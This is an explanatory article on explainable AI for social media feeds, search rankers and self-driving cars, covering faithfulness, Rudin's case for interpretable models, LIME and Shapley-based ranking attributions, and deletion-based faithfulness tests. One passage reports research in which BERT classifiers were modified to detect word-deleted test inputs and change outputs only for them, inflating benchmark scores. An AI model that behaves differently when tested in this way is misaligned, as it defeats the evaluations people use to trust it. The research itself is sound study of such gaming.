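# Explaining the decisions of AI systems in social media feeds, search engines and self-driving cars

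## The three kinds of system and what it means to explain one

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how people can find out why an AI system produced a particular output. Conventional software rarely needs such a field because a programmer writes its rules, and anyone with the code and enough patience can trace a result back through them. With a machine-learning model, the programmer writes only a training procedure, which sets the model's parameters (often millions or billions of numbers) from examples. A person who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about why one post appeared above another or why a car braked. A learned model is opaque if people cannot follow its decisions by reading its code or parameters.

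Social media feeds, search engines and self-driving cars all use opaque models, but each product runs a sequence of steps, some of which people can read and understand. An explanation of a decision has to start with the step that determined it.

### How the systems work

When someone opens a social media app, the platform first gathers candidates: posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts from strangers that the user might like. A ranker, the model that scores candidates so that the platform can put them in order, then makes engagement predictions. For each post it estimates the probability that this user will like it, answer it, share it or report it. The platform combines the estimates into one score, typically a weighted sum:

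$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives that action. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10 (both invented). A post with a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A second post, with a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, scores 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 and ranks higher. Anyone who has the weights can see that the second post ranks higher because of replies, but can't tell from them why the model put its chance of a reply at 4%.

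Filters remove duplicates and posts from blocked accounts, and some of these filters run before the scoring. A final set of rules reorders the remaining posts, for instance so that one author does not fill the screen. *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the readme file of the published code for X's feed, describes a system that works in broadly this way.

A search engine has far too many documents to run a large model on each one for every query, so it works in two stages. The retrieval stage may match words, using an index that lists the documents containing each word and a formula that gives a document points for containing the query's words, with more points for rare words. Or it may use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for queries and documents so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "cheap flights" can then find a page about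 low-cost airfares. In the second stage, a neural ranker rescores the best candidates against the query, and the new scores set the order. The ranker only scores pages that retrieval found, so the reason a page is missing from the results can be in a different part of the system from the reason a page is ranked eighth.

Self-driving cars come in two designs. In the modular one, a perception module turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A prediction module estimates where each object will go, and a planning module chooses a trajectory, the path the car is to follow for the next few seconds. Each module may be an opaque network, yet what passes between them is readable, and an engineer can check whether the list of objects included the pedestrian. An end-to-end driving model is one trained network that turns sensor data into a trajectory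 or into control commands. It need not produce any such list along the way. (Some newer driving models write out reasons in words as well, which is no guarantee that the words had any part in the driving.)

### Where the opacity comes from

People call all of these systems black boxes, and the phrase covers several problems. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) uses it both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that a company keeps secret. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could interpret it if its owner published it. Publishing the parameters of a neural ranker,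 however, would give readers only a very long list of numbers. Explaining its decisions requires a method that extracts an explanation from the trained model, or a different model in its place.

A model's size can also make it hard to understand. LambdaMART, a standard ranking method, builds decision trees, and a person can read any one tree as a series of yes-or-no tests. But state-of-the-art versions often use thousands of deep, wide trees (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*), and nobody can follow their sum. Lucchese, Nardini and colleagues (2022), in *ILMART*, address this by restricting each tree to one input feature or one pair of features. Their model for one benchmark still has 1,365 trees, but an analyst can add up all the trees that use the same feature and plot the total as a single curve, so size alone does not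 make a model unreadable.

Personalisation matters most in feeds. The same code and parameters give every user a different order because the user's own history is among the inputs, and nobody can reproduce the result without that history. Access to the user's data can help, as can an audit, in which people who do not run the system study its behaviour using enough accounts to show a pattern. Similarly, an investigator who had a self-driving car's complete software could not rerun a decision without a recording of what the sensors picked up.

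### What counts as an explanation

A faithful explanation describes what produced the model's decision. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to the model's output. The system highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it do better at their task because the more convincing highlights accompany the correct answers, but the highlights contain no information about how the model reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings nor improved user performance can measure faithfulness.

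Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single decision, such as why a hotel came first for a particular query. A global explanation covers the model's general behaviour, such as how a hotel's score falls as its distance from the centre grows.

Then there is the matter of when the explanation enters. A post-hoc explanation is one that somebody makes for a model that is already trained, without changing it. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of an input (a document with some words removed, say), records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of the simple model then serve as the explanation. A model that is interpretable by design, by contrast, has a form that lets people read some or all of its steps directly. Zhuang and colleagues, who worked at Google, built a ranker of this kind and illustrated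 it with hotel search. The score of a hotel is

$$F(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{x}) = \sum_j w_j(\mathbf{q})\, f_j(x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is one feature of the hotel, such as its price, and $f_j$ is a learned curve that turns this feature alone into a sub-score. The context $\mathbf{q}$ (the user's device, for example) only sets the weights $w_j$. There is a neat reason for that. The context is the same for every hotel in the list, so a separate term for it would raise all the scores equally and leave the order as it was. An analyst can plot each curve, and the plots show the very arithmetic that produces the ranking.

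*Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reports that most search models that researchers present as interpretable by design are only partly so. Some select a passage as the reason for a score and then pass it to an opaque network. Jacovi and Goldberg want developers to test such models for faithfulness just as they would test a post-hoc method. They cite attention, a set of weights inside many language models, as a cautionary example. Researchers had treated these weights as directly showing which words mattered, until later experiments cast doubt on this.

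Feeds and search engines raise one more distinction, between explaining a score and explaining an order. In an example from Anand and colleagues, a ranker scores documents for the query "can you do yoga from a chair", and the top five scores run from 9.37 down to 9.29. A buying guide to yoga ball chairs is fourth with 9.31, just above a page of chair yoga poses for seniors. Words like "yoga" and "chair" may explain why the guide scored above 9, but they would explain the other page's score equally well. An explanation of the order has to identify what caused the 0.02 difference between the two documents, and explaining the whole list requires doing this for every such pair.

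### Who asks, and what they ask

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles on user studies of explanation. Among the types of question they list from earlier work are "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to". Different people put them to feeds, search engines and cars:

| Who asks | The question | What would answer it |
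|---|---|---|
| User of a feed or search engine | Why am I seeing this? | A local explanation of one result |
| Author of a post or web page | Why did so few people see mine, and what could I change? | A comparison with the items that ranked higher, or a change that would have altered the result |
| Engineer | Which step went wrong, and what happens if I alter it? | The output of each step, and experiments on the model |
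| Regulator | How does the system treat people in general, and does the company describe it correctly? | A global explanation, with outside evidence to check it |
| Passenger | Why did the car brake, and what will it do next? | A short statement in time to be of use |
| Crash investigator | What did the car detect, when, and how did that lead to the collision? | Recorded data and a faithful account of the decision |

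An explanation that serves one of these people may be useless to another. A passenger might be content with "slowing for a cyclist", while an investigator needs to know whether the cyclist affected the braking at all. Following a 2018 paper by Lipton, *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) holds that no single post-hoc method has all the properties that different groups need.

### A short history

Readable decision models are older than computers. Rudin mentions a 1928 scoring system that gave offenders points for traits supposed to predict whether they would break the terms of their release. In the 1970s, specialists wrote expert systems by hand as sets of if-then rules. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani published generalized additive models, the family the hotel ranker belongs to, in 1986. Rudin dates the study of interpretability in machine learning to the early 1990s at the latest.

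The success of deep learning turned explainable AI from a small specialism into a large field. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, called for proposals on the subject, and Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME. A year later Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, which computes how much each input contributes to an output. Researchers soon applied both methods to search. Anand and colleagues collected 68 papers at least partly relevant to explaining search, mostly from 2018 to 2022. By then other groups had begun testing the explanations, often with discouraging results, and some researchers doubted the whole approach.

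### Rudin's argument and the question of lost accuracy

Rudin, the best-known of the doubters, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, instead of explaining opaque ones.

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person relying on it cannot tell which cases those are. A substitute model can also reproduce the outputs while using quite different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that the scores may depend on age and criminal history, both of which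 correlate with race in the data.

The dilemma is a strong objection to promises of perfect faithfulness but a weaker one to more modest claims. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation, being an approximation, must lose information, and they propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. A summary can omit most of a calculation and still correctly identify the input that decided the result, but whether a given method does so needs to be tested.

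The usual reply to Rudin concerns accuracy: interpretable models, people say, perform worse. She calls this a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. The DARPA call illustrated the supposed trade-off with a chart that, as she notes, came from no data at all. Her counter-example is a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three; for everybody else it predicts none. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and its error rates on the same county's data are similar. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

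$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

so that with $\lambda = 0.01$ an extra rule earns its place only by cutting the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem, and Rudin admits that interpretable models can take considerably more work to build.

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Rudin and her co-authors think this is uncommon. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), they argue that many problems have a large set of almost equally accurate models, and that a large set is more likely to contain an interpretable one. Measurements from fields other than search give this view some support. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*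 (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque models were more accurate but the loss from using an interpretable one was limited. It also cites a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off, but also no inherent advantage in explainability for interpretable models.

The results for ranking look less favourable to interpretable models. Web30K, a public Microsoft benchmark, describes each pairing of a query and a document by 136 features with known meanings, so it is the kind of structured data on which Rudin expects little difference between interpretable and opaque models. Ranking quality is measured here by nDCG, scored out of 100, which gives most credit for relevant documents near the top. For the first five results, Zhuang and colleagues' additive ranker scored 43.29, against 45.38 for an opaque neural network.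 In a separate experiment on the first ten results, Lucchese and colleagues got 47.05 when each tree used a single feature and 49.55 when they also allowed 46 pairs of features. An unrestricted LambdaMART scores close to 52, and they call the remaining gap "marked". A gap of about two points is modest, but a search company that competes on quality may be unwilling to accept it.

Commercial habit is another obstacle. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) observes that industry prefers off-the-shelf, general-purpose models and considers interpretability afterwards, so the builders of interpretable models are always catching up. Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, is a recent attempt to close that gap. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe training it with an added layer that splits each output into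 contributions from labelled concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000, and an unlabelled remainder. They report average benchmark results within about 10% of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the developer's own figures, and part of every output may still lack a readable explanation because of the unlabelled remainder. Still, the results make it harder to assume that a large network must be wholly opaque to be useful.

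How far Rudin's argument applies to feeds, search and driving depends on the stakes. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), she and David Carlson count online advertising among the low-stakes uses for which machine learning was developed, and placing one post in one feed seems similarly low-stakes. A ranking rule that affects every user at once is harder to classify. A car's choice of path is clearly high-stakes. It also depends heavily on camera images, and Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for computer vision, although she thinks developers can build some forms of it into vision models without losing accuracy. She suggests a rule that would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes uses wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. Under such a rule, whether a car maker could use an opaque model would depend on whether an equally good interpretable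 driving model exists. Until somebody builds one, engineers and investigators have to work with post-hoc explanations and recorded data.

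## Attributing a ranking to words and other inputs

Feature attribution is the most popular kind of post-hoc explanation, according to Anand and colleagues. It gives each input a number for how much that input contributed to an output. These numbers are easy to get when a feed adds up weighted probabilities of likes and replies, because each term of the sum is a contribution. A neural network that scores a document against a query has no such list of terms, so an analyst has to change the input, run the network again and compare the outputs.

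Suppose a ranker scores a document for the query "chair yoga", and an analyst also has the ranker score copies of the document with one or both of these words deleted. The numbers are invented, and the last column concerns a rival document whose score stays at 7.

| Query words left in the document | Score | Ahead of the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | No |
| "chair" only | 2 | No |
| "yoga" only | 3 | No |
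| Both | 9 | Yes |

### Removing one word at a time

The simplest experiment is ablation, in which the analyst removes one input and takes the fall in the score as that input's attribution. Removing "chair" lowers the score from 9 to 3, a fall of 6, and removing "yoga" lowers it from 9 to 2, a fall of 7. These attributions add up to 13, more than the whole score. "Chair" alone adds 2, "yoga" alone adds 3, and having both adds another 4, which ablation counts twice. Ablation gives too little credit when words can stand in for each other. If either word alone were enough for a 9, removing one would change nothing, and both would get zero.

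Ablation can still be informative. Qiao, Xiong and colleagues (2019) used it in *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking* to study BERT, a Google language model, which they had trained to rank passages from MS MARCO, a dataset built around questions that people had typed into Bing. For a sample of 100 queries, they removed one random word from each candidate passage, excluding stopwords such as "the", and compared the new score with the old one. Most passages scored near 0 or near 1 and stayed there, but a few dropped from about 1 to nearly 0. The researchers inspected the influential words by hand and found that many were words from the query or close paraphrases, such as "macchiato" and "coffee" for a question about what a macchiato coffee drink is. In an older neural ranker, the score depended more evenly on many words, and the influential ones were less closely related to the query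 ("visible mark", for the same question).

BERT's score seems to depend on a few words in each passage, often exact matches. The evidence is a scatter plot and some chosen examples, so it is hard to say how few words matter or how often they are exact matches. The same study's result on attention weights is firmer. BERT gave stopwords as much attention as other words, but removing them did not affect the quality of the ranking.

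### Fitting a simple model to altered copies

LIME, by contrast, removes several words at once, at random, and fits its linear model $g$ to the scores of many such copies. In the version for rankers that *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* (2022) sets out, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{j} k(d'_j, d)\,\bigl(g(d'_j) - s_j\bigr)^2 + \alpha\,|\Theta|, \qquad k(d'_j, d) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{dist}(d'_j, d)^2}{h}\right)$$

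where $d$ is the original document, $d'_j$ is an altered copy and $s_j$ is the ranker's score for that copy. The weight $k$ makes copies that resemble the original count for more. The last term penalises large coefficients $\Theta$, which keeps the explanation short.

If we leave out the penalty and give all four versions of the yoga document equal weight, the best fit is −1, plus 4 if "chair" is present, plus 5 if "yoga" is present. It predicts −1, 3, 4 and 8, each wrong by one point, because a linear model can't capture the joint effect of the two words. If $h$ is very small instead, the copies nearest the original get almost all the weight, and the coefficients move towards 6 and 7, the numbers from ablation. Both pairs of coefficients correctly describe the ranker over neighbourhoods of different sizes, but a user who gets only a bar chart can't tell which neighbourhood the analyst picked.

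### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. Applied to a model, it averages an input's added effect over every order in which the inputs can be added. If "chair" comes first it adds 2, and "yoga" then adds 7. If "yoga" comes first it adds 3, and "chair" then adds 6. The averages are 4 for "chair" and 5 for "yoga", and they add up to 9. For $m$ inputs, the value of input $i$ is

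$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $M$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

The attraction of this formula is a uniqueness result, which Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, restate for rankings. Only the Shapley value has all of these properties:

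- The attributions add up to the difference between the output with all inputs and the output with none.
- An input that never changes the output gets zero.
- Two inputs with the same effect in every combination get the same number.
- If an input adds at least as much in one model as in another, whatever else is present, its attribution in that model is at least as large.

The result settles how to divide a total. It leaves open which total to divide, and for a ranking there are several candidates.

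### Explaining a score and explaining an order

The values 4 and 5 explain why the document scored 9. Explaining why it ranked above the rival, which scored 7, requires a different $v$, equal to 1 if the document beats 7 and 0 otherwise. The document beats 7 only when it contains both words. In either order, the first word added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each word gets one half and "yoga" loses its small advantage. If the rival had scored 2.5 instead, "yoga" alone would have beaten it but "chair" alone would not, so "yoga" would get all the credit. The credit differs across the three cases because $v$ differs, even though the document, the ranker and the formula are the same.

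Singh and Anand (2018) built this choice into *EXS*, a search engine that explains its results. LIME was designed for classifiers, which output class probabilities, so they had to turn a ranker's scores into something similar. In the simplest version, an altered copy of a document counts as "relevant" if it scores higher than the $k$th result, and as "irrelevant" otherwise. A second version uses the copy's score divided by the top document's score, capped at 1, and a third uses the copy's position in the list. EXS makes 2,000 altered copies and shows the fitted model's coefficients as a bar chart of words.

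A user can also select two results and get an explanation of why one ranks above the other. EXS then uses the lower document's score as the threshold. For the buying guide in the earlier chair yoga results, this would pick out the words that keep it above the next page and omit most of the reasons for its high score. EXS alters only the higher document, so if the lower page is behind because its own text is missing something, the chart can't show that.

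Singh and Anand demonstrate EXS on a single query, "Rail Strikes", over a collection of news articles. EXS identified "railway" and "union" as the words that put one article above another. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how well the fitted model matched the ranker, so it may not reflect how the ranker ordered the articles.

LIRME, which Verma and Ganguly published in 2019, skips the conversion and fits the linear model directly to the scores. *TRIVEA* (2023), which describes a visual tool for explaining rankings, gives a practical reason for preferring scores to ranks. A document in first place can't rise any further, so its rank can show LIME which alterations hurt it but not which ones help. The evidence for LIRME is also weak. Its developers tested it on a ranker that uses word statistics and checked whether the explanations highlighted the "right" words, which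 they took from documents that human judges had marked as relevant. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) suggests that this definition of the right words may be the method's biggest flaw. A more basic problem is that a word can be typical of relevant documents without affecting the ranker's score.

### Attributions for whole lists

EXS and LIRME explain one document at a time. To explain a whole list, an analyst needs a single number that measures how much the list changes when inputs are missing. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) mostly uses Kendall's tau, which is the share of document pairs whose order stays the same minus the share whose order changes. It runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (reversed), and serves as $v$ in the Shapley formula.

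They also remove each input from all the documents at once, which can completely change how much credit each input gets. In the yoga example, the rival's score stayed at 7. Suppose instead that the rival loses the same words as the document, and scores 7 with both words, 4 with only "chair", 1 with only "yoga" and 0 with neither. The document is ahead whenever "yoga" is present (3 to 1 with "yoga" alone, 9 to 7 with both words) and never ahead without it, so "yoga" gets all the credit. "Chair" gets none because it helps the rival at least as much as it helps the document.

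Heuss and colleagues illustrate the point with an invented model that ranks job applicants. It adds up skills, experience and grades, and multiplies the total by 0.1 for nearly anyone who lacks the minimum requirements. In one test, every applicant meets the requirements. An ordinary Shapley explanation of the individual scores still ranks the requirements as the most important input, which is correct for explaining a score. But changing "yes" to "no" for every applicant would divide all the scores by ten without changing their order, so RankingSHAP gives the requirements a value of about zero. In another test, the model penalises graduates of one university. This should make the university more important, but its importance rises only in RankingSHAP's explanation.

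Heuss and colleagues then ran the method on two public collections in which numerical features describe each document: MQ2008, with 800 queries and 46 features, and MSLR-10k, with 10,000 queries and 136 features. Nobody knows the true importance of the features, so they measured errors against their own definition of importance, which they estimated with 65,536 samples. RankingSHAP placed the three most important features an average of 0.1 places off on MQ2008 and 0.7 on MSLR-10k. Averaging the ordinary Shapley values of the top five documents gave errors of 2.7 and 24.1 places. The comparison shows that RankingSHAP comes close to its own definition with less computation and that explanations of scores are a poor substitute for it, but not that the definition is right.

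Chowdhury and colleagues divide up nDCG, the measure of ranking quality. Before scaling, it is

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{rel_j}{\log_2(j+1)}$$

where $rel_j$ is the relevance of the document in place $j$. Dividing by the best possible DCG gives a number between 0 and 1. Take two documents with relevance 9 and 7. In the right order they have an nDCG of 1, and in the wrong order 0.945. Kendall's tau would go from 1 to −1 for the same swap. A word that swaps two nearly equal documents therefore matters little under nDCG and as much as any other swap under tau.

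RankSHAP can take the relevance values from the ranker's own scores or from labels by human judges. With the ranker's scores, the original order is perfect by definition, and the attributions explain how the ranker arrived at it. With human labels, the attributions explain how good the list is, so a word that lifted a useless page to the top would get a negative number even though it strongly affected the order.

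Chowdhury and colleagues also claim that RankingSHAP lacks all four of Shapley's properties, while Heuss and colleagues say it inherits them. Heuss and colleagues seem to be right, because the uniqueness result holds for any rule that assigns a number to each set of inputs, and agreement with the original order is such a rule. The objections in *RankSHAP* concern a fitting formula that compares the ranker's order with that of a fitted model, and RankingSHAP doesn't use that formula.

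Chowdhury and colleagues took 250 queries each from MS MARCO and Robust04, a collection of news articles, and explained four rankers: a word-matching formula and models based on BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They kept the seven words with the largest attributions, scored each document by adding up the attributions of those it contained, and used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting order with the original. In a separate study, 30 people saw sets of five passages with a bar chart of attributions and tried to put the passages in the ranker's order. The table gives the results for BERT on MS MARCO. Rank-LIME, from *Rank-LIME* (2022), extends LIME to whole lists.

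| Method | Top 10 documents | Top 100 documents | People ordering 5 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.23 |
| EXS | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Rank-LIME | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| RankSHAP | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

A tau of 0.59 means that about 80% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.39 means about 70%, where guessing would get 50%. Seven words can therefore explain much of the order of a short list, but less of a long one. Among human readers, RankSHAP's advantage over its strongest competitor is smaller than the reported 19.1%, because 0.56 is only about 8% more than 0.52. The automatic test also doesn't suit the method well. If a word correctly pushes documents down, removing it damages the order, so RankSHAP gives the word a positive number. The test then moves documents containing that word up.

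### Methods that use the inside of the model

Everything so far treats the ranker as a sealed box. An analyst who has its parameters can compute the gradient instead, meaning the rate at which the score changes as each input changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the inputs, and similar calculations produce heat maps on camera images. But the gradient can be close to zero for an input that matters a great deal. If a score is already near its maximum of 1, a slight change to the word "macchiato" may barely move it, although deleting the word would bring it down. Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$, such as an empty document, to the actual input $x$:

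$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

In *How Does BERT Rerank Passages?*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2021) used another internal method. They added noise to BERT's representation of each token (a word or part of a word) and trained the noise levels to be as high as possible without spoiling the prediction. Tokens that could tolerate little noise got high attributions. Many of them were near the start of the passage, which suggested that BERT ranks passages higher when they begin with the important information. A good use of attributions is to suggest hypotheses like this one for more direct experiments. When the researchers reversed the order of the sentences, the share of queries with a relevant passage in first place fell from 27.6% to 18.1%.

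They also deleted tokens from the top-ranked passage, starting with the least important, until it fell to second place. On average, they had to delete 22.5% of the passage, and they conclude that top passages are robust. But that is surprisingly little if a few words decide the score, as Qiao and colleagues found. This is probably because the best passages all have scores very close to 1, so a drop too small to notice on a plot of scores can still move a passage out of first place.

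### Computation, damaged text and the choice of baseline

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every combination of inputs. Twenty words have 1,048,576 combinations, and 136 features have about $10^{41}$. In practice, analysts estimate the values from a sample of combinations, using KernelSHAP. It fits a linear model as LIME does, but weights the combinations so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. RankSHAP used 5,000 samples per explanation. Each sample requires ranking the list again, so a list of 100 documents takes up to 500,000 scorings, far too many for a search engine to do while a user waits.

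Sampling also introduces randomness, so a second run on the same document can produce different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this randomness among the sources of uncertainty in LIME. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, explanations from EXS and LIRME often change substantially after minor edits to a document. Some of these changes may be faithful to the ranker, since BERT's own score can drop sharply when one word is removed. If the ranker's behaviour has stayed much the same, the change is a fault in the explanation.

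A passage with a third of its words removed is unlike anything the ranker was trained on, so part of the change in score may be due to the broken language. Numerical features pose a different problem because they are often correlated. Replacing them one by one can create a page that contains none of the query's words yet has a high word-matching score. No such page exists, but the ranker's output for it still goes into the average. Chowdhury and colleagues list their method's assumption that features are independent as a limitation. Even when the combinations are possible, two features that carry the same information tend to share the credit, so each looks less important than the information is.

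Finally, the analyst has to decide what it means for an input to be absent. Replacing "yoga" with "pilates" is a different experiment from deleting it, because it explains the page's score relative to that of a page about pilates. RankingSHAP replaces absent inputs with values from other documents (100 for MQ2008, but only 20 for MSLR-10k, to save time). Anand and colleagues describe a study by Fernando and others that applied DeepSHAP, a faster relative of SHAP for neural networks, to search rankers with several kinds of baseline document. The explanations changed with the baseline, and the most important words largely agreed with LIME's for only some baselines. No single baseline gave the best explanations for all three rankers in the study, so an attribution means little unless the analyst also states what the input was compared with.

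## Testing whether an attribution matches the model

Nobody knows in advance how much each word contributed to a neural ranker's score, so researchers can't check an attribution directly. They usually test it by deleting the inputs it ranks highest and measuring how much the model's output changes.

### Deleting the top inputs, or keeping only those

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two widely used measures for a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer for a text $x$, and let $r$ be the words with the highest attributions. Then

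$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words and $m(r)$ is the output when the model gets only those words. If the attribution is faithful, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency, despite its name, should be low.

Suppose a ranker puts the probability that a page is relevant to "chair yoga" at 0.90, and two attribution methods each pick two words from the page (the numbers are invented):

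| Top two words | Output without them | Output with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "chair", "yoga" | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| "free", "guide" | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The attribution that picked "chair" and "yoga" does better on both measures. But if the page also contained "seated asanas", and the ranker treated this as equivalent, deleting "chair" and "yoga" might lower the output only to 0.88. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.02, although the two words alone still produce 0.80, and a tester who used only one of the measures would miss this discrepancy.

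The scores also depend on how many words the tester deletes. DeYoung and colleagues set the number to the average length of the passages that people had marked as evidence in each dataset. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) argues that this makes scores from different datasets incomparable. DeYoung and colleagues also averaged scores over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%, and included random attributions for comparison. For a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, average comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random attributions. Of the three explanation methods, attention agreed best with the passages that people had marked but was the least faithful by this measure.

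### What deletion does to the input

Deletion tests share a weakness with the attribution methods they check, because both rely on altered text that the model never saw in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that the model's output for such text depends partly on chance factors, such as the random weights it started with.

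Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much a model's reaction to texts with words removed can distort the scores. They added a component to BERT classifiers that recognised these texts and changed the output only for them. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness score for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions and explanations for intact reviews stayed the same. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME on the unmodified classifier. Ordinary models have no such component, but a developer who optimised a model for the benchmark could produce something similar unintentionally.

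One remedy, known as ROAR, is to delete the top inputs from all the training and test data, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. The new model has been trained on data with gaps, but Hsia and colleagues point out that it is a different model from the one that needed explaining. Other researchers fill the gaps with realistic content, sometimes from a generative network, according to the review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022). *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) applies this approach to video, regenerating the input instead of retraining the model. As a control, it deletes an equal number of inputs at random.

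With images, the tester has to choose what replaces a deleted pixel, and this choice can determine which attribution method scores best. For example, if a model's output is $x_1 + 5x_2$, with $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 1$, setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output by 10 and setting $x_2$ to zero changes it by 5, so $x_1$ looks more important. Adding 0.5 to each input in turn changes the output by 0.5 and 2.5, so $x_2$ looks more important. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that for linear models, a deletion test with zeros favours Integrated Gradients, among others, while a test with random noise favours the plain gradient. In the paper's experiments, which scored over 15 methods on more than 2,000 photographs with a standard image network, the ranking of the methods also changed with the replacement. Replacements that removed more information made the images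 less natural.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) found a related bias with images of handwritten digits. Explanations made by replacing pixels with zeros scored best when the test also used zeros, but lost that lead when the test removed pixels in another way. A good deletion score may only mean that the explanation and the test remove information in the same way.

### Models with a known answer

Another option is to run the attribution method on a transparent reference model, where the tester can calculate each feature's true contribution. Anand and colleagues describe this as a substitute for the ground-truth explanations that search lacks. The additive hotel ranker from Zhuang and colleagues would work as the reference model. If its curves show that price adds 3 points to a hotel's score and distance adds 1, compared with some baseline hotel, a method that reports 1 for price and 3 for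 distance is wrong.

Additive models are easy to explain. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) states that most attribution methods get linear models right, so passing a test on one is little evidence that a method will work on a network in which words have joint effects. With joint effects, there may also be no single true answer. In the earlier yoga example, Shapley values gave 4 and 5 while ablation gave 6 and 7, and both results were correct.

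*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) gets closer to realistic conditions by training opaque networks on images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one determines the label. A heat map that highlights the other object must be wrong. The maps mostly highlighted the correct object. This is encouraging, but the result may not hold for street scenes, which contain far more objects.

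### Randomising the weights

If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by computing a heat map for a trained image network, replacing the weights of its top layer with random numbers, and computing the map again. They continued down to the bottom layer, randomising one more layer each time and comparing each new map with the original.

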